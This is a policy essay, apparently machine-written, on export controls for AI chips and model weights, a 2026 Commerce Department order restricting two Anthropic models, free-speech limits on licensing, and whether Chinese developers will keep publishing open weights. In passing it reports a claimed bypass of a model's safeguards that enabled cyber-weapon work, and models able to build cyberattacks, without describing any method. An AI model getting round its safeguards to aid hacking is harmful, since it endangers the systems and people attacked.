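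At four bits per weight, the largest K2-Horizon model would fill about 190 gigabytes and fit on a single B300. It uses 23 billion weights per token, less than a quarter as many as K3, but it does not yet match K3's performance. It came second to GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on which Moonshot lists GLM-5.2 at 82.7 and K3 at 88.3. *K2-Horizon* also reports that the model is well behind GLM-5.2 on physics research problems. Small models often keep up better in programming than in knowledge-heavy subjects, so the fourfold fall in weights used per token probably doesn't apply to everything K3 can do.

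Prices have also been falling, at rates that vary even more widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Current prices are a poor guide to the underlying cost. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions this year, which suggests that shortages and competition affect prices as much as efficiency does.

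The objection is correct for small groups, and it makes chip controls look even less useful. A gang that has to rent a whole server to run K3 today may be able to run an equally good model in a year on one or two chips, which no plausible export rule could keep it from getting.

The usual reply is that states and large companies will want something better than K3. While small models were catching up with older ones, the best open-weight models were getting bigger, and K3 has 1.75 times as many weights as V4 Pro. K3 fits on eight chips, but Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more, connected by fast links, because that is more efficient with many users. A company that competes with the best American models will want K3's successors and the hardware to match. But better models don't always need more hardware. According to Spheron, K3.1 Pro has a file the same size as K3's and also runs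 on one B300 server, so anyone who already had a server for K3 could upgrade without buying more hardware.

Greater efficiency also helps both sides, as it does in training, so it doesn't change how many agents one country can run compared with another. A limit on volume therefore remains useful where a country's position relative to a rival matters, as in the race to develop the next model, but becomes less useful where the rival only needs to reach a fixed amount. If each agent of K3's ability needed a quarter as much computing power a year from now, ten million of them would take about 3 million H100-equivalents even at the rate Umans measured, which is close to what Chinese companies already have.

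## Controls on the models themselves: the 2025 rule on weights and the 2026 order to Anthropic

Chip controls do little to stop a small group from running a dangerous model, so a government worried about such groups has to act before anyone can download the model. The United States has twice applied export law to models themselves. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the Commerce Control List, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and the government dropped the order within three weeks.

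### The classification for weights

The January 2025 entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS considered the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Developers can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the proxy is loose. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training operations is right, the entry would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025.

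The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country. It made an exception for companies based in the United States and close allies, which could send weights to their own sites in most of the world if they stored them securely. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on controlled chips, even if they had since been compressed or trained further. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights home. The bureau warned cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans, since a provider that helped with the training might be aiding an illegal export.

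The same Chinese company could have avoided all this by posting its weights online, because the entry excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the system. BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That was sensible, since there is little point in requiring a license for a model when a better one is free to download, but the control would have covered less each time a new open-weight model surpassed the previous best.

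Morrison Foerster notes that the entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. Nobody can say what it would have achieved. The leading American developers already had commercial reasons to guard their weights, and thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

### Three weeks without Fable

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model and worked with them to reduce its risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On 12 June it nevertheless received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company shut both models down worldwide within hours because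 it could not sort its users by nationality.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

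Outsiders can't settle this without the test results. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which would be surprising if the danger were serious. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

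On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not restore Fable. A few days later the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July, but it had also been available for a few days in June, so Moonshot could have had access to it then as well as in the two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared.

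*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to keep up such a restriction while others offer comparable abilities. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and that anyone who had lost access to Fable could download it instead. But GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it was not an equal substitute. The government also got the safeguards in return for lifting the order. The order therefore seems to have worked as a bargaining tool, but for three weeks Anthropic's customers, including people defending computer systems, could not use its best public model.

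### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately impose a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. It has sent many such letters about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, but it had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world for an online service.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the legal definition of an export best, because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights may therefore need a licence under the deemed-export rule. But a customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without ever receiving the weights.

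Most of the legal precedents suggest that letting foreigners use a model over a network is not an export. BIS's old advice on renting computing power also covered software used this way, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The essay also draws a parallel with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not an export. It's therefore hard to see why distillation, a similarly laborious way of extracting a model's abilities, should make every conversation with the model an export.

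The government could reply that distilling a model is much more practical than recovering source code, as the campaigns against Claude suggest. But distillation doesn't give anyone Claude's weights, and most foreign customers aren't distilling it.

Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, regardless of who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in arms-export rules, tested whether public models could produce information that those rules would probably cover, and an article in Just Security concludes that the concern is real. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it would justify controls only on particular answers. Commerce's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their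 answers would help someone build.

The letter's stated authority was also narrower than its effect. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law may well cover the weights, but it doesn't define using a hosted model as an export.

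The critics have the stronger case, though no court had ruled on it before the government withdrew the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June. The House had passed Lawler's Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. BIS was more careful in its November rule, which regulates deliveries of chips. But Commerce's June letter worked without a court ruling, because Anthropic obeyed it the same day.

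### What remains possible before release

An order like Lutnick's works only on a company that can still withhold the model. Anthropic could switch Fable off because the weights were on servers it controlled. If it had published them, the same letter could at most have stopped it from supplying more copies, and the exclusion for published material might have let it continue even that. A letter to Moonshot would have had even less effect, because Commerce can threaten a Chinese company's supply of American chips but can't make a company in Beijing get permission before publishing weights.

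Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right control points. If so, the last control point for an American model is the decision to publish it. The United States can act on Chinese models earlier, by limiting access to chips and to the American models their developers learn from, or later, through the companies that host the finished models. The case for testing, licensing or delaying a release therefore applies mainly to American developers, unless other governments adopt similar rules.

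Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release a model by assessing its risks, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. The tests would have to differ from those for a closed model because users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards. Testers should first try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. The developer could then publish the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data and try again, or offer it only as a hosted service.

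A licence requirement would also let the government refuse permission. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to create such a system, with clear standards and a defined procedure. Mayer Brown suggests that, in the meantime, BIS could publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Developers would then at least know which models worried the government.

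A delay hurts the developer less than a refusal and may achieve much of the same benefit, especially against hacking, because defenders can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before attackers get one like it. Something like this happened in June, when both Anthropic and another American developer gave selected partners access to a new model first. But one country can't extend the delay indefinitely. Suppose American law made a developer hold its weights back for six months, and an equally capable Chinese model appeared as a download after four. For the last two months, the delay would hurt the American developer while protecting almost nobody.

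### Free speech and licensing

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases protected source code because programmers read it, but people don't read a model's billions of weights. Mark and Scher (2025) therefore think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, which courts rarely accept.

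Published weights also have a practical use that makes them easier to regulate than a pamphlet, since a downloaded model can write both essays and malicious software. But people use models to produce and receive huge amounts of ordinary speech, and researchers study published weights to learn how models work. A court could reasonably rule either way, and might treat a limit on a few models capable of dangerous hacking quite differently from a general ban.

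Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech, which he accepts is unclear. The Supreme Court provided a model for these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to uphold a ban, and bear the burden of proof there. The appeals judges in *Bernstein* found the encryption rules unconstitutional partly because the rules lacked such limits.

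Lutnick's letter would have failed every part of that test. He gave no public standard for what made a model too dangerous and no date by which he would decide on a licence, and a customer had to be the one to go to court. A system with fixed limits would be slower to set up but harder to use against a company the government dislikes. Its main difficulty would be time, because testing a model properly may take weeks. If the deadline came before the tests were finished, officials would have to either allow the release or ask a judge to block it with little evidence. The law could reduce that problem by requiring developers to give testers access well before the planned release.

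### Measures against foreign open models

Since the United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, most proposals for dealing with Chinese models target their American users. The proposals include the possible Entity List designations and the bills to stop federal agencies and defence contractors from using the models. Another Lawfare article mentions holding companies liable for hosting them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

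Procurement bans are easiest to defend when the concern is the user's own security. The Pentagon has good reason not to run software from a rival country's companies if it can't fully inspect it, even if others use it. But such bans do nothing about misuse. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would mostly shield American AI companies from competition. Anthropic would benefit from that ban, so its opposition is more credible than that of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models.

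Rules for hosts would affect more people than a procurement ban. Running K3 takes a whole server, so most users go through a hosting company, and the government can regulate those in the United States. Truth on the Market also urges policymakers to pay more attention to companies that provide access to models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from, so an American host could offer K3 if it passed. This would protect ordinary customers from an unsafe model, but a criminal could still download the same model and run it on a rented server.

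Restrictions on American open models face a different objection, that they would send users to Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model and many can't afford to depend on closed ones, so they will build on whatever is open. Rio de Janeiro's city government has already published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for just under 16 per cent, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) by Longpre and colleagues. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and a company may serve millions of people from a single download. The figures also predate the Chinese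 models of 2026, which are much better.

They suggest that many users had turned to Chinese models without any American restriction pushing them to. American companies mostly keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so requiring a licence for only the most dangerous open models would have little effect on the students and city governments who use open models now. A broad restriction would help Chinese developers much more. It would remove the smaller American models that people build on, and people would use Qwen or DeepSeek for the same tasks, with no gain in safety.

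### Will Chinese developers go on publishing?

All these arguments assume that Chinese companies will keep giving their best models away. Beijing could stop them. On 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). President Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech on 17 July.

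Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's speech did not settle the matter. Xi did encourage "open source and openness", but the next of his four points was about security and control, and Chinese policy has long claimed to want both equally. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before today's language models. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two, and that it did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable.

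Free models have so far put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that are short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, because other hosts can serve the users those companies have to turn away.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this. A model might help opponents of the Communist Party write and organise, but they would still have to reach people over networks that check identities and monitor what users say. He adds that the best models can require millions of dollars of hardware, though renting a server costs far less.

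He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a likelier trigger. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks, which criminals can use against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro afterward, so if Beijing has a limit, it is evidently higher. A serious attack on China with a Chinese model could change that quickly. Beijing might also restrict only the most capable models, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* sees signs of such a policy. It would resemble the tiered releases that Özcan and colleagues recommend. If Washington did the same, a delay in releasing dangerous models would no longer end as soon as the next Chinese model could be downloaded.

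Closing Chinese models would hardly weaken China, because its government and companies would keep the weights. Foreign users would lose the most. The subtitle of CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* frames this as an issue of "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. A government that has built its services on Qwen could keep the version it has, but would have to pay for access to better ones or find another developer. Criminals would also be left with older models.

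American chip policy may influence Beijing's choice. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips could serve foreign customers itself, charge them, and stop releasing weights for competing hosts to use. Large sales of H200s would therefore weaken one of the reasons to publish. Tighter controls would leave more developers in Moonshot's position, with a model that foreigners want and too few chips to serve them.
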